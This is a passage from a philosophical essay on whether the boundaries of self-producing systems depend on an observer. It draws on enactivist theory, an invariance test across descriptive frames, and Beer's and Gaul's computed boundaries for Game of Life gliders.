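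By 1997, Varela was writing that a living unity, in defining what it is, also "defines what remains exterior to it". This goes further than the joint essay, in which nothing in the cell specifies what the cell is not. If he means only that anything with an edge has an outside, the claim is uncontroversial and is also true of an oil drop. It is much stronger if he means that the outside appears to a bacterium in some way.

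The philosopher Evan Thompson, who wrote *The Embodied Mind* with Varela and Eleanor Rosch, takes the stronger reading. He sets it out as a chain of five claims in *Life and mind* (2004).

1. Life is autopoiesis, which requires a boundary, a network of molecular reactions inside it, and the production of both by the network.
2. An autopoietic system gives rise to a self, in the form of a living body.
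3. A self brings with it a world of its own.
4. This world is the sense that the organism makes of its environment.
5. Making sense of the environment is cognition, in the minimal form of successful sensing and moving.

Thompson does not extend the argument to consciousness, which he doesn't think sense-making has to involve. The boundary appears at the start of the argument and does not depend on the later claims, which build on it. A reader could accept the first claim, and the second if "self" means no more than a body, without accepting the rest. Discussing Thompson's later book *Mind in Life*, Wheeler describes the resulting view as one on which inside and outside emerge together from the network's own activity.

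Thompson and Varela belong to the enactive approach, which explains minds in terms of how living things keep themselves going. Barrett, in *The Normative Turn in Enactive Theory*, traces its ideas about values and norms to Varela, Thompson and Rosch. He credits a 2002 paper by Andreas Weber and Varela with starting a later "normative turn", led by Ezequiel Di Paolo and his colleagues. For Di Paolo, self-production defines both a unity and a norm, which is "to keep the unity going and distinct". On this view, an organism can succeed or fail at maintaining its boundary.

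In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde make a self-defined boundary a condition of being an agent. An agent must define its own individuality, be an active source of its interactions, and regulate them according to norms. They contrast an agent with the table, pen, paper, computer and lamp that make up somebody's workplace. Nothing about these objects makes them one system, and an observer groups them because doing so is useful. In their view, robots often count as agents only because their parts are bolted together and a designer finds their behaviour coherent.

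Barandiaran and colleagues use a regress to argue that an agent must distinguish itself from its environment. If an agent needed an observer to make that distinction, the observer would need a second observer, and so on without end. An entity that distinguishes itself stops the regress. The argument shows that outside observers cannot supply every identity, but it doesn't show where the series ends. Someone could hold that it ends with human beings, who distinguish both themselves and bacteria. To show that it ends with the bacterium, Barandiaran and colleagues have to appeal to the bacterium's chemistry. They do so later in the paper, where they write that a living system marks itself off from its surroundings by continually regenerating itself and its membrane.

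Their examples show that having a boundary is separate from acting. A gas in a container is not an individual, because the container limits it from outside. A cell that takes in water by passive osmosis is an individual, but it is not acting as an agent in that interaction, because its organization does not drive the flow. A bacterium that uses its metabolism to swim towards food meets all three conditions.

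### Circles and arrows

Villalobos and Ward (2015), in *Living Systems*, accept the circular dynamics but deny that purposes or a point of view follow from them. A bacterium's movements and what it senses depend on each other. An observer can say that the process begins with sensing and ends with moving, but the reverse is just as correct. They compare the process to a circle, which, unlike an arrow, has no beginning, end or direction. They argue that its circularity therefore cannot be what directs it towards the environment.

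They also explain that it seems to point there because observers stand in the part of the loop between the organism's movements and its senses, and naturally take that part as the target of the rest.

Enactivists could reply that a bacterium responds to some features of its surroundings and ignores others. But a candle flame also depends on the oxygen in the air and does not use the argon, and nobody concludes that the flame values or seeks oxygen. Villalobos and Ward allow that circularity and selective response together might be enough for a point of view, but they say enactivists would then need to explain why the combination is enough when neither is enough alone. They also leave open that some other argument might justify talk of purposes.

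Villalobos and Ward quote a 2003 remark of Maturana's that seems to cast doubt on boundaries as well. He says that for a living system operating as a closed system, "there is no inside or outside", because it has no way of making the distinction. Villalobos and Ward apply this to the organization of sensing and moving, and say expressly that they are not talking about physical boundaries. If the remark were about membranes, it would contradict the essay Maturana wrote with Varela. It concerns what the system can tell apart, and a thing can have a surface without being able to tell its inside from its outside, as a stone does.

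Their objection does rule out deriving the organism's boundary from the loop of sensing and moving alone. In *Mind in Life*, Thompson writes that this loop produces a "sensorimotor self" and, with it, an inside and an outside. But if the water is as much a link in the loop as the flagella are, nothing about the loop justifies placing the boundary at the membrane. Maturana and Varela's rule about feedback had already led to the same result, since it put the glucose inside the larger machine.

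The objection does not apply to production. The bacterium makes its lipids and enzymes but not the water or the sucrose, and that difference does not depend on the observer. It is also clear what belongs to a circle even if the circle has no direction, just as anyone can see who is dancing in a ring that has no first dancer.

Villalobos and Ward weaken one part of the original case. They point out that for Maturana every system's structure determines how it reacts to what happens to it, and that his own examples included push-button machines. Pressing the button on a tape recorder starts playback but doesn't specify how the recorder plays. So if a bacterium has no inputs simply because its structure determines its responses, then a tape recorder has none either, and only the bacterium's production of its own parts distinguishes it from the machine.

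Enactivists can find an answer to the image of the circle in Barandiaran and colleagues, who wrote six years before the criticism. They describe an agent in state *S* and an environment in state *E* with three equations:

d*S*/d*t* = *F*<sub>Q</sub>(*S*, *E*)

d*E*/d*t* = *G*<sub>Q</sub>(*S*, *E*)

Δ*p* = *H*<sub>T</sub>(*S*), where *p* is part of *Q*

In the first two, each side changes in a way that depends on both, under a set of conditions *Q*, so they are symmetrical, as the circle is. In the third, the agent's state alters some of those conditions during some interval *T*, which the environment typically does not do. Their example is a diver on a cliff. A person who dives and a person who slips fall in almost the same way, and gravity governs nearly all of each fall. But the diver's muscles caused the change from standing on rock to falling freely. Similarly, a gliding bird uses little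 of its own energy but still steers.

If this is right, the parts of the loop do not all play the same role. It may also distinguish the bacterium from the flame. A flame's heat draws in fresh air, but a flame short of oxygen does nothing different to get more, whereas a bacterium heading away from sugar tumbles and sets off in a new direction. Whether such a difference amounts to having a purpose is still disputed.

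The asymmetry between agent and environment cannot be what gives a bacterium its boundary. The equations use separate symbols for the agent and the environment from the start, so somebody must have divided the two before asking which of them changes the conditions of their interaction. Barandiaran and colleagues accept this when they call individuality a precondition of the other two requirements. Elsewhere in the paper, they write that agents define themselves as individuals partly through their actions, which is harder to defend.

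Heras-Escribano, Noble and de Pinedo, in *The only wrong cell is the dead one*, object that this is circular, because it defines individuality by action and action by norms, while the norm is to keep the individual going. They also doubt that a bacterium can follow norms at all, because nobody can correct it. For the boundary, enactivists can avoid this circularity by leaving action out of the definition of an individual. The cell that takes in water by osmosis qualifies as an individual without acting, because it makes its own membrane.

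## Four senses in which a boundary can depend on an observer

Someone who says that a bacterium's boundary depends on the observer could mean any of four things.

1. *The description claim:* any description of a boundary has a describer.
2. *The frame claim:* which boundary an investigator finds depends on the frame, meaning the choice of component kinds, relations between processes, and timescale that comes before applying the autopoietic criterion. Given a frame, the answer is fixed.
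3. *The purpose claim:* only the observer's purposes can settle which frame to use.
4. *The existence claim:* no boundary exists apart from an act of distinction.

The description claim is Maturana's remark that everything said is said by an observer. It is true of every boundary, but nothing else on the list follows from it. *Self-Organization and Artificial Life* (2019), a review, draws a stronger conclusion from it when discussing how a system's boundaries depend on the observer. The review argues that descriptions are partly subjective because observers necessarily make them. But observers also make descriptions of the melting point of lead, so the argument isn't specific to boundaries.

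The frame, purpose and existence claims say more, and people often defend one of them with evidence for another.

### Five cases

The frame claim does not imply the existence claim, because velocity fits the first but not the second. A passenger sitting on a train has a velocity of zero relative to the carriage and perhaps 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track, so velocity has a single value only relative to a given frame of reference. But the Moon was moving relative to the Earth long before anyone could choose a frame.

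The frame claim does not imply the purpose claim either, because something other than a purpose might favour one frame, or all the frames might be equally good. The purpose claim also does not imply the frame claim. A carpenter chooses between inches and centimetres for convenience, and the table has the same edges in both. The two claims are troubling only in combination. If different frames give different boundaries, and only a purpose can favour one frame over another, then the boundary people draw depends on what they want.

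A constellation is a closer comparison because it has an outline. The stars of Orion lie at very different distances and appear close together only from our part of the galaxy. A viewing position and a rule for joining bright stars would determine a figure, but people drew Orion without any such rule. The existence claim applies to the figure, which would not exist without observers, but not to the stars.

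The existence claim is also true of a national border. Suppose a treaty puts the border along the middle of a river. There was no border before the treaty, but now the river determines where it runs, and surveyors can get it wrong. They may still need a frame, because "the middle" could mean the line halfway between the banks or the deepest channel. So a boundary can exist because of people without being wherever an observer says it is.

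"An act of distinction" is also ambiguous, since Maturana allowed that an entity other than an observer could perform one. If a cell's own chemistry can perform one, the existence claim could be true of cells on a planet with no observers and no purposes. The claim makes boundaries depend on observers only if observers perform all the acts.

The existence claim fails for a crystal of salt. Salt crystallized in drying seas long before anyone distinguished one crystal from another, and each crystal ended where its lattice stopped. The frame matters a little. *Morphological stability and identity in self-organizing systems* describes a metal sphere that has a clear surface at the scale of a metre. At the scale of electrons, some leave the sphere while others join it, and it is not clear when an electron stops being part of it. The essay also denies that there is any purely objective way to separate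 an object from its environment, but the sphere shows only that a surface can be blurred in one frame and still be in nearly the same place in all the coarser ones. The same is true of the salt.

The existence claim also fails for a cell, as the history of the plague bacterium shows. It fails for the embryos described in *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* too, though they might suggest otherwise. If an experimenter scratches the sheet of cells that makes up an early embryo, each island of cells can become an embryo of its own. The sheet can contain anywhere from zero to about half a dozen "selves". The genes do not fix that number, but the scratches and the cells' responses do, and a person who only watches does not change it. The same paper calls an agent "just a model in the mind of some other agent", but the embryos give little reason to believe this.

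The frame claim is harder to judge for a cell than for a crystal. A crystal has one obvious relation to follow, the repeating arrangement of its atoms, whereas a cell has many kinds of components that depend on one another in many ways.

### Whether only purposes can choose the frame

Systems theorists often accept the purpose claim for systems in general. In *Systems and Distinctions; Duality and Complementarity*, Goguen and Varela (1991) write that people divide the world into systems and environments for various purposes, and that the world doesn't come already divided this way.

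In his preface to Maturana and Varela's essay, the cybernetician Stafford Beer points out that if a car is a system for getting from A to B, the water in its radiator is an input and the car's movement is an output. But if two men push the car up to another one, connect the batteries, start the engine and run it hard in neutral, movement becomes an input and hotter water is one of the outputs. An onlooker who did not know about flat batteries would struggle to say what the system was. The example illustrates observer-dependence better for inputs and outputs than for boundaries, because the car ends at its bumpers in both cases.

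Gershenson and Heylighen, in *When Can we Call a System Self-organizing?* (2003), make the case with arithmetic. They consider a system with four possible states, a1, a2, b1 and b2. At first a1 and b1 each have probability 0.1, while a2 and b2 each have 0.4. Later a1 and a2 have 0.2 each, and b1 and b2 have 0.3 each. Uncertainty about the state is the statistical entropy

*H* = −Σ *P*(*s*) log₂ *P*(*s*),

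and a fall in *H* counts as self-organization. An observer can keep the four states separate or group them in pairs.

| Description | *H* before | *H* after |
|---|---|---|
| Four separate states | 1.72 | 1.97 |
| a1 with a2, b1 with b2 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| a1 with b1, a2 with b2 | 0.72 | 1.00 |

Entropy falls under one grouping and rises under the other two descriptions, although the system's behavior is the same in all three. The authors find the same pattern in a simulated swarm. As scattered, motionless agents gather, their positions become more ordered and their velocities less ordered. The authors conclude that self-organization is a way of observing systems rather than a class of systems. They add that this doesn't make it unreal, since any dynamical system will show it under some description.

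This is good evidence for the frame claim, including the part about fixed answers, because anyone who adopts a given grouping gets the same entropy. For the role of purpose, Gershenson and Heylighen use another example of Stafford Beer's. Ice cream that melts on a table has become disorganized for anyone who wanted to eat it, but a physicist can see order in its reaching equilibrium with the room. An observer's purpose can evidently determine the frame, though the example doesn't rule out that other things can too.

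Gershenson and Heylighen instead propose choosing the description that makes the system's next state easiest to predict from its present one. This doesn't quite get rid of purposes. Someone who lumps all four states into one can predict the next state perfectly, because there is only one. To exclude that description, one has to say what is worth predicting.

*Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (2026) defines two measures on a physical system, which it calls intelligence and consciousness, and puts an agent's boundary where both are highest. A boundary that is too coarse scores lower because it loses distinctions the system needs for goal-directed work. The calculation does not include the observer's purpose, but somebody had to choose the two measures, and there is no general reason why both should peak at the same boundary.

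An observer's body could also determine the frame. *Is quantum mechanics merely a theory for us?* (2025) points out that quantum mechanics does not specify how to divide the world into a system and its environment. The paper argues that where an agent draws this line depends on which variables its instruments can detect and how coarse a description it can exploit, both of which depend on the agent's physical makeup. Two observers with the same purpose might then use different frames because one lacks the other's senses. The frame would still depend on an observer, but the word "only" in the purpose claim looks too strong.

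Some realists object to the frame claim itself. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that nearly every agent has many plausible boundaries, and that important quantities, such as the best policy for a learning agent, can change with the boundary. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) replies that this would make agency a property of perspective rather than an objective feature of the system.

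That reply is too quick, because velocity depends on a frame without being a matter of perspective. The realist does have a point, though, because velocities convert from one frame to another by a simple rule. Someone who knows a passenger's velocity relative to the train, and the train's relative to the track, can work out the passenger's velocity relative to the track. Nobody has a comparable rule for the boundaries of agents or cells. Without one, a realist would do better to look for boundaries that many frames share, just as the speed at which two trains approach each other is the same, at everyday speeds, whether measured from either train or from the platform.

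### The invariance test

The autopoietic criterion can be treated as a function *A*(*h*, *f*). The physical history *h* is what all the matter in a region does over a period. The frame *f* = (*C*, *R*, *τ*) specifies the kinds of component *C*, the relation *R* that makes one process count as supporting another, and the timescale *τ* over which the support has to operate. The function's value is a set of boundaries, which may be empty, as one would expect for a sterile flask, or contain one or more boundaries.

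Boundaries from different frames need a common description before anyone can compare them, such as the region of space they enclose or the physical processes they include. The investigator also has to say how close two boundaries must be to count as the same. The definition is then:

A boundary *b* is invariant over a class *F* of frames if, for every *f* in *F*, the set *A*(*h*, *f*) contains a boundary that matches *b*.

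In an invented example, a catalyst in a tidal pool turns dissolved fuel into pieces of a wall. New catalyst forms only on the wall's inner face. The catalyst also makes a gum that seeps out and coats the wall, shielding it from sunlight that would otherwise destroy it within a week. Suppose the criterion is to find the largest set of processes with closure and draw the boundary around what those processes make.

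| Frame | Components | One process supports another if it | Timescale | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *f*₁ | Single molecules | makes something the other uses | A month | Outside of the wall |
| *f*₂ | Patches of wall, clusters of catalyst, lumps of gum | makes something the other uses | A month | Outside of the wall |
| *f*₃ | Single molecules | makes or protects something the other uses | A month | Outside of the gum |

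Under *f*₁ and *f*₂, gum production is outside the set because it needs the catalyst but makes nothing that the other processes use. Under *f*₃, it belongs to the set because it protects the wall on which the catalyst forms. The wall's boundary is therefore invariant over the class containing *f*₁ and *f*₂, but not over the class containing all three. This result doesn't require any disagreement about the chemistry, since people who use *f*₁ can accept that the gum shields the wall and still deny that shielding is the right sort of support.

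Without the word "largest", the criterion would return both boundaries under *f*₃, because wall production and catalyst production support each other there too. The wall's boundary would then be invariant over all three frames. The criterion therefore has to stay the same while the frame varies.

The result also depends on which frames *F* contains. Any boundary is invariant if *F* contains only the frame that returned it, and probably no boundary is invariant over every conceivable frame. An investigator should therefore state and justify *F* before looking at the results.

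Some of the reasons can come from the theory. Bich and Arnellos, in *Autopoiesis Autonomy and Organizational Biology*, argue that autopoiesis involves self-production and intrinsic instability, and that only domains with properties like those of molecules can realize it. If they are right, a frame whose components are job titles, for example, is inadmissible. Maturana and Varela define autopoiesis by relations of production, and their definition would probably rule out *f*₃. People have purposes in asking about autopoiesis, but the theory then limits which relations they can count.

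If all the admissible frames give the same boundary, the choice between them is a convention, like the carpenter's choice of units. A frame that gives no boundary may be too coarse to show one, but a frame that gives a different boundary conflicts with the others. The purpose claim becomes important only if neither the theory nor the physics can rule out the conflicting frame.

The test can't refute the existence claim, because it takes a history *h* as given. Someone who accepts that claim will say that *h* is itself an observer's description. They could run the test and find the same agreements between frames, but they would take these to be agreements between descriptions.

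### Where Maturana, the 1980 book and the enactivists stand

Maturana accepts the description claim throughout, and in a 1978 paper he also asserts the existence claim. He comes close to the frame claim in the same paper, where he writes that an observer who specifies a system to be explained also determines what its components could be, and that choosing the components determines the domain in which the system exists. He doesn't say whether two such choices could lead to the same boundary, and he doesn't clearly endorse the purpose claim. His "standard observer" is closer to the idea that the observer's body determines the frame, because what this observer can distinguish depends on its properties.

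The 1980 book is less consistent, partly because it combines texts with different aims. Its glossary defines a system as "any definable set of components", so people can group things as they please. Under its definition of "unity", the process that specifies a unity may be "conceptual or physical". A physical process needs no observer, so under this definition the existence claim does not make a cell's boundary observer-dependent.

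Maturana and Varela write that every observation implies a theoretical perspective, and that when a cell plays an allopoietic role in a larger system, the role belongs to "a frame of reference defined by the observer". But they seem to assume that one frame is correct for the cell's autopoietic boundary, since they tell the observer to draw the distinction in the cell's own domain.

Enactivists reject the existence claim for living things, at least if only observers can make distinctions. Barandiaran and colleagues' account of agency requires a system to define its own individuality. Varela writes in *The Creative Circle* that the cell "draws itself out of a homogeneous background". This is compatible with what he and Goguen say about people dividing up the world if cells are an exception. Stafford Beer reads the theory similarly, as a remedy for the arbitrariness of recognizing systems.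 But Varela's background is a soup of molecules, so he has chosen the kind of component before the cell draws itself out.

Cummins (2014) addresses framing more explicitly in *Agency is Distinct from Autonomy*, arguing that the concept of agency is tied to the observer and to how the observer frames the observation. He thinks enactivists probably know this already, but that people may badly misunderstand them if they don't say so. His point concerns agency, which he separates from autonomy, so an enactivist could accept it and still hold that a cell's boundary is the same in every reasonable frame.

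Timescale gets the least attention in these texts. In an appendix on the nervous system, Maturana and Varela write that time is a dimension of descriptions, not a feature of the surroundings. Taken literally, this would mean the observer always supplies the timescale. Yet their definition requires components to regenerate the network continuously, and the time a bacterium takes to replace an enzyme does not depend on anyone's description.

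## Boundaries computed in cellular automata

A cellular automaton is a simulated grid whose squares all update at each time step according to one known rule. That rule is the automaton's entire physics, and the grid and time step set its smallest parts and shortest timescale. Observers therefore cannot disagree about a boundary because one of them has missed a reaction, as may happen with a living bacterium, whose reactions nobody has fully listed. If a self-producing system has an objective boundary anywhere, it should be possible to compute one in a cellular automaton.

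### The Game of Life and the glider

The mathematician John Conway invented the best-known cellular automaton, the Game of Life, in 1970. Each square, or cell, is either on or off and has eight neighbours, counting diagonals. An on cell stays on if two or three of its neighbours are on, and otherwise goes off. An off cell comes on if exactly three of its neighbours are on. *Biological arrow of time* (2024) gives this rule as a list of deaths, survivals and births.

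A glider is a pattern of five cells that are on. After four steps the same shape reappears one square further along a diagonal, although no cell has moved. Gliders are not part of the rule, and nobody has to draw one for it to appear. Beer (2020), in *An Investigation into the Origin of Autopoiesis*, filled grids of 100 by 100 cells at random and counted the gliders over time. When between 20 and 60 per cent of the cells started on, the number of gliders peaked after about 60 steps and then slowly fell. The starting grids contained a few gliders, but their surroundings destroyed almost all of them at the first step. Nearly all the gliders present one step later were new.

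### From neighbourhoods to a closed graph

Beer first examined the glider as an autopoietic system in *Autopoiesis and cognition in the game of life* (2004). He later developed a method that treats Conway's rule as a physics that gives rise to a simple chemistry, with on cells and off cells as the two kinds of molecule. A process is a three-by-three neighbourhood of cells together with the next state of its centre cell. Production processes turn an off cell on, destruction processes turn an on cell off, and the remaining processes maintain a cell's current state.

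One process supports another if the result of the first is part of the neighbourhood that triggers the second one step later. An investigator who follows a glider and records every such link gets a graph in which the points are processes and the arrows show which processes support which.

To do this, the investigator has to know which cells belong to the glider. People usually identify it with its five on cells, but these do not enclose anything, so they leave it without the boundary that autopoiesis requires. Beer therefore counts every off cell that touches an on cell as part of the boundary. In this drawing of one glider, `#` marks an on cell, `o` a boundary cell and `.` a cell outside:

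```
. o o o .
. o # o o
o o o # o
o # # # o
o o o o o
```

The glider now has 22 cells, of which 17 are off. Gaul (2025), in *Biological Organisation and Viability*, defends including the off cells on the grounds that anything outside the glider has to change a boundary cell before it can affect an on cell. This is because an on cell's next state depends only on its own state and those of its eight neighbours, all of which now lie inside the glider. The boundary separates the glider from its surroundings, as a membrane does, although its off cells are the same kind of cell as the off cells elsewhere on the grid.

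Boundary cells have neighbours outside the glider. In the drawing, the second cell of the third row touches three on cells and one outside cell. This boundary cell turns on if the outside cell is off, but stays off if the outside cell is on, because it then has four on neighbours. To allow for every possible environment, Beer leaves the outside cells unspecified and traces each result they could produce.

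*Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles* (Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul, 2024) contains the complete graph, which has 352 processes and 5,912 links. A glider has two basic shapes, each with a mirror image, and each of these can point in four directions. That makes 16 configurations of 22 cells each, with one process per cell.

Thirty-two of the 352 processes receive links but send none. They produce what Beer and colleagues call waste, cells that the glider leaves behind as it moves. These processes are outside the network by the definition of closure, because they support nothing in it, yet they take place at cells that belong to the 17-cell boundary. The network boundary and the physical boundary therefore do not quite coincide, even in this simple world. The mismatch matters little here, since Gaul shows that anyone who deletes the 32 processes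 can work out the missing cells from the rest. On a page about the project, Gaul still lists the relation between operational and physical boundaries as a question to pursue.

### What the graph determines

The graph records which processes support which, but not where they are. Beer and colleagues recover the positions from the links. They treat each process as a jigsaw piece, because its nine cells have fixed relative positions and its links restrict which processes can lie next to each other. Their algorithm joins the pieces that fit, then merges any two groups that contain the same process. It produces 16 layouts, which are the glider's 16 configurations.

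They then work out what the surroundings can do to a glider without destroying it. Together, the links between two layouts describe a transition from one configuration to another, and environments that cause equivalent transitions form a class. There are six classes of survivable environment. According to Gaul, four apply to the glider's wedge shape, which leaves two for its other shape, the rocket. Two of the six have the same effect as empty space, and the other four make the glider do something it would not do by itself.

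Beer had already found the same six classes in *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life* (2014) by computing the glider's response to every possible environment. Because that calculation did not use the graph, the agreement is good evidence that the graph captures how gliders behave.

Finally, Beer and colleagues count the environments that a glider survives. Each environment consists of the ring of cells around the glider and a second ring around that, 78 cells in total. The second ring matters because the glider moves into part of the first, and the second ring helps determine the state of the cells there. Each cell can be on or off, so there are 2<sup>78</sup> possible environments.

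| Arrangement of the 78 cells | Number |
|---|---|
| Glider in the centre that survives the next step | 183,360,743,800,832 |
| Glider in the centre that does not survive it | 143,876,619,822,432,256 |
| No glider in the centre | 302,231,310,843,676,727,443,456 |

A glider survives a single step in only about one in 786 of the arrangements that contain it, which helps explain why so few gliders in Beer's random starting grids lasted.

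A cell in the second ring can thus determine whether a glider survives without being part of the glider. Similarly, a person needs the oxygen in a room to survive, but nobody counts the room as part of the person. The graph gives a reason for placing the boundary where it does, because it contains the processes that the glider's own processes support.

Anyone who accepts these definitions will get the same totals. In this frame, the components are on and off cells, the relation is that one process supplies an input to another, and the timescale is one step. The glider is therefore a clear example of one part of the frame claim, that a given frame has a fixed answer. It doesn't yet show whether another reasonable frame would give the same answer.

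### Finer grids

The method also gives definite answers on finer grids. Gaul tests it on Larger than Life, a family of automata in which each cell responds to every cell within a radius ρ. The neighbourhood, including the cell itself, is a square of (2ρ + 1) by (2ρ + 1) cells, and the Game of Life is the case where ρ is 1. At radius 5 a neighbourhood has 121 cells, and one rule supports both a 6-by-6 block that never changes and "bugs" that travel across the grid like gliders. Gaul derives closed graphs for the block and the bugs, and the graph of one bug has 1,539 processes.

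Gaul treats a larger radius as dividing the same area into smaller squares, so a neighbourhood always covers the same amount of space. In the limit, space is continuous, although time still passes in steps. *RealLife* (2010) proves that the automata themselves converge to this limit.

A continuous block has infinitely many processes, so a finite graph cannot describe it. Gaul instead uses a graphon, a function that gives the link, if any, between any two processes. To check whether the finite graphs approach the graphon, Gaul calculates how often a small test graph's links would match those of the large graph when it is placed there at random. The graphs converge if this frequency approaches the graphon's value for every test graph.

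The simplest test graph is a single process that keeps an on cell on. In a block at radius ρ, the on cells form a square with sides of ρ + 1 cells, and the boundary adds ρ cells on each side, so the whole block is 3ρ + 1 cells wide. The share of processes that keep an on cell on is therefore

(ρ + 1)² / (3ρ + 1)²,

which approaches 1/9, the same value as for the graphon.

The widths also show how far the boundary itself moves. If the neighbourhood radius is the unit of length, each cell is 1/ρ wide and the whole block is 3 + 1/ρ wide.

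| Radius in cells | Share of processes that keep an on cell on | Width of block, including boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.250 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 0.141 | 3.20 |
| 25 | 0.117 | 3.04 |
| Continuous limit | 0.111 | 3.00 |

The boundary moves a lot between the coarsest grid and the next one in the table, but hardly at all once the grid is fine. If small differences still counted as a match, the boundary would pass the invariance test over all sufficiently fine grids.

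The evidence for the graphs as a whole is weaker. Gaul also tried a test graph with two linked processes, and its frequency approached the graphon's value, though unevenly. Gaul says this is not a proof, which would have to cover every test graph. Blocks are known to exist in the continuous world, but nobody has proved that travelling bugs do. Gaul's calculations show that Conway's rule is the only one in the family that supports the glider, so the glider has no finer version.

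Gaul shows only that a fine grid can approximate continuous space well, at least for blocks. Changing the radius changes the rule, so a block at radius 5 and a block at radius 25 belong to different automata. The convergence result does not imply that two people watching the same Game of Life would find the same boundary if one of them grouped the cells into larger tiles and looked for processes among the tiles.

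### What the investigator still chooses

Beer started with a pattern he already knew and extracted its graph by following it across an empty grid. Gaul notes that one could in principle generate networks at random and test which are autopoietic, but considers this impractical. Choosing a starting pattern seems as harmless as choosing a candidate for the six-step key.

A more substantial choice is how much of the candidate's behaviour to include. A glider in empty space passes through only four of its 16 configurations, and these four have a closed graph of their own. Someone who adopted the smaller graph would have to say that when an encounter turns a glider onto a new course, the glider ceases to exist and another replaces it, whereas someone with the full graph would say that the same glider has turned. Both would still draw the boundary around the same 22 cells at any given step.

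The decision to count cells that are off as components changes the glider's boundary. Without them, the glider consists of five cells and has no enclosing edge. Gaul argues against excluding them by imagining a grid in which every cell is on. If only on cells mattered, this grid would contain a glider at every position at once.

The same problem shows up in the formula Beer uses for the density of gliders on a random grid. If each cell is on with probability *p*, the expected number of gliders per position is

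16*p*<sup>5</sup>(1 − *p*)<sup>17</sup>.

This is highest when *p* is 5/22, or about 0.23, and a grid of 10,000 cells then contains about one glider on average. Without the factor for the 17 off cells, the formula would be 16*p*<sup>5</sup>, which is highest on a full grid, where every cell has eight on neighbours and goes off at the next step, so no glider would travel. The off cells belong in the account because the pattern does not behave like a glider without them.

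This is a good reason to count the off cells, but it does not show that the boundary must be exactly one ring thick or contain only off cells. Gaul allows that other investigators could extend the network past the boundary, or include on cells in the boundary, without necessarily misinterpreting autopoiesis. Gaul does insist on some kind of physical boundary. *Autocatalysis, Autopoiesis, and the Opportunity Cost of Individuality* (2024), however, uses a computational model to reconsider whether self-producing entities need a spatial boundary at all.

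The investigator also decides which configurations count as the same individual. Beer treats a glider as the same individual from one step to the next if the later glider lies entirely within the earlier one's light cone, the cells that an influence travelling one square per step could have reached. A stricter rule would classify some surviving gliders as new ones without changing the number of gliders on the grid.

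Beer and colleagues acknowledge that their result is "partially observer dependent" for a related reason. They count a glider as destroyed if anything disrupts its organization to any degree. Their figures would change if they counted a glider as surviving when it re-formed immediately afterwards. In Gaul's example, the surroundings of a radius-5 block turn on two extra cells in its boundary, and the block returns to normal one step later if nothing else disturbs it. Gaul thinks it is arbitrary, as far as autopoiesis is concerned, whether the shape during that step is still the block. This choice also affects the spatial boundary, because for one step there is either a slightly misshapen block or no block at all.

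Gaul calls a thing emergent if an observer who abstracts its organization from a structure gains a new way of describing what happens. Gaul concludes that emergence is "necessarily relative to an observer", and that the correct organization for describing an organism is the one that a community of observers finds most useful by its scientific standards. Gaul adds that the choice is not arbitrary. The graph of a Game of Life block, for example, would be a poor model of a bacterium because it would not predict what the bacterium does.

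This is close to the purpose claim, which the glider only partly supports. People choose to talk about a glider rather than 22 separate cells because it is useful, but it is useful because the pattern keeps its form as it crosses the grid, whether or not anyone is watching. The rule also determines which environments destroy the glider. An observer's interests explain why anyone computes the glider's boundary, but not why the calculation gives the same six classes as a search through every environment.

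### The 1974 simulation

Varela, Maturana and Uribe made the first attempt to simulate autopoiesis on a grid in a 1974 paper. Their simulation contains particles of substrate, a catalyst, and particles called links. The catalyst turns substrate into links, the links bond into chains, and occasionally a link decays back into substrate. Substrate can pass through a chain, but links and the catalyst cannot. In the run they published, a chain closed around the catalyst. When one of its links decayed, a link from inside filled the gap.

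The simulated cell's boundary is easier to recognize than the glider's because it consists of its own kind of particle. *Recursive Distinctioning* (2016) compares the two and describes both as naturally occurring, which is fair in the sense that nobody has to place either on the grid by hand. But the programmers wrote the boundary particle and its tendency to form chains into the simulated cell's rules, whereas Conway's rule contains nothing specifically for making boundaries.

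Barry McMullin, a researcher in artificial life, re-examined the simulation in the 1990s. A program that followed the published description did not reproduce the reported repairs. The links inside the cell bonded with one another, leaving too few free to fill a gap in the boundary. In the original code, McMullin found a rule that stopped free links from bonding with one another near an existing chain. The 1974 paper had left this rule out. He and Varela reported in 1997 that the boundary could repair itself once the program included it.

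For more than twenty years, then, anyone who trusted the paper would have wrongly believed that the published rules produced a self-repairing boundary. Running the program was enough to show that they didn't. This supports the view that a system's rules determine whether it maintains a boundary, regardless of what observers think. It is also a reason for caution in making the same judgment about bacteria, which are far more complex, since omitting one rule was enough to give the wrong answer in a model with three kinds of particle.

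Gaul also objects that researchers have run many simulations of spatial models of this kind but have never written out the network of processes that makes up the individual, as opposed to the underlying chemistry. A person identifies the 1974 cell by looking at the grid and seeing a closed chain, whereas for the glider there is a graph that others can check.

### A measure that needs the boundary first

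Fernández, Maldonado and Gershenson (2013), in *Information Measures of Complexity, Emergence, Self-organization, Homeostasis, and Autopoiesis*, take a different approach and give autopoiesis a number. They start with the Shannon information of a variable, scaled to run from 0 for a variable that never changes to 1 for one whose values are all equally frequent. They call this *E*, for emergence, and define

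*S* = 1 − *E*,

*C* = 4*ES*,

*A* = *C*(system) / *C*(environment).

*S* stands for self-organization and *C* for complexity, which is highest when *E* and *S* are equal. *A* measures autopoiesis, and a value above 1 means the system is more complex than its environment.

They tried the measure on pairs of randomly wired networks, with 32 nodes as the system and 96 as its environment. The average *A* ranged from about 0.39 to 3.4, depending on how many connections the nodes had. They also applied it to a simulated Arctic lake, with algae and cyanobacteria as the system and the nutrients and physical conditions of the water as the environment. For the lake, *A* was above 1 in every comparison.

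In both cases the researchers had to choose which variables made up the system before they could calculate anything. The formula works for any division, and swapping the system and the environment changes the result from *A* to 1/*A*. It also does not measure whether the system makes its own parts. Fernández and colleagues point out that *S* is the same whether a system produces its own order or something outside imposes it. A high value of *A* may reflect how a system copes with its environment, but it is not a test of self-production in Maturana and Varela's sense.

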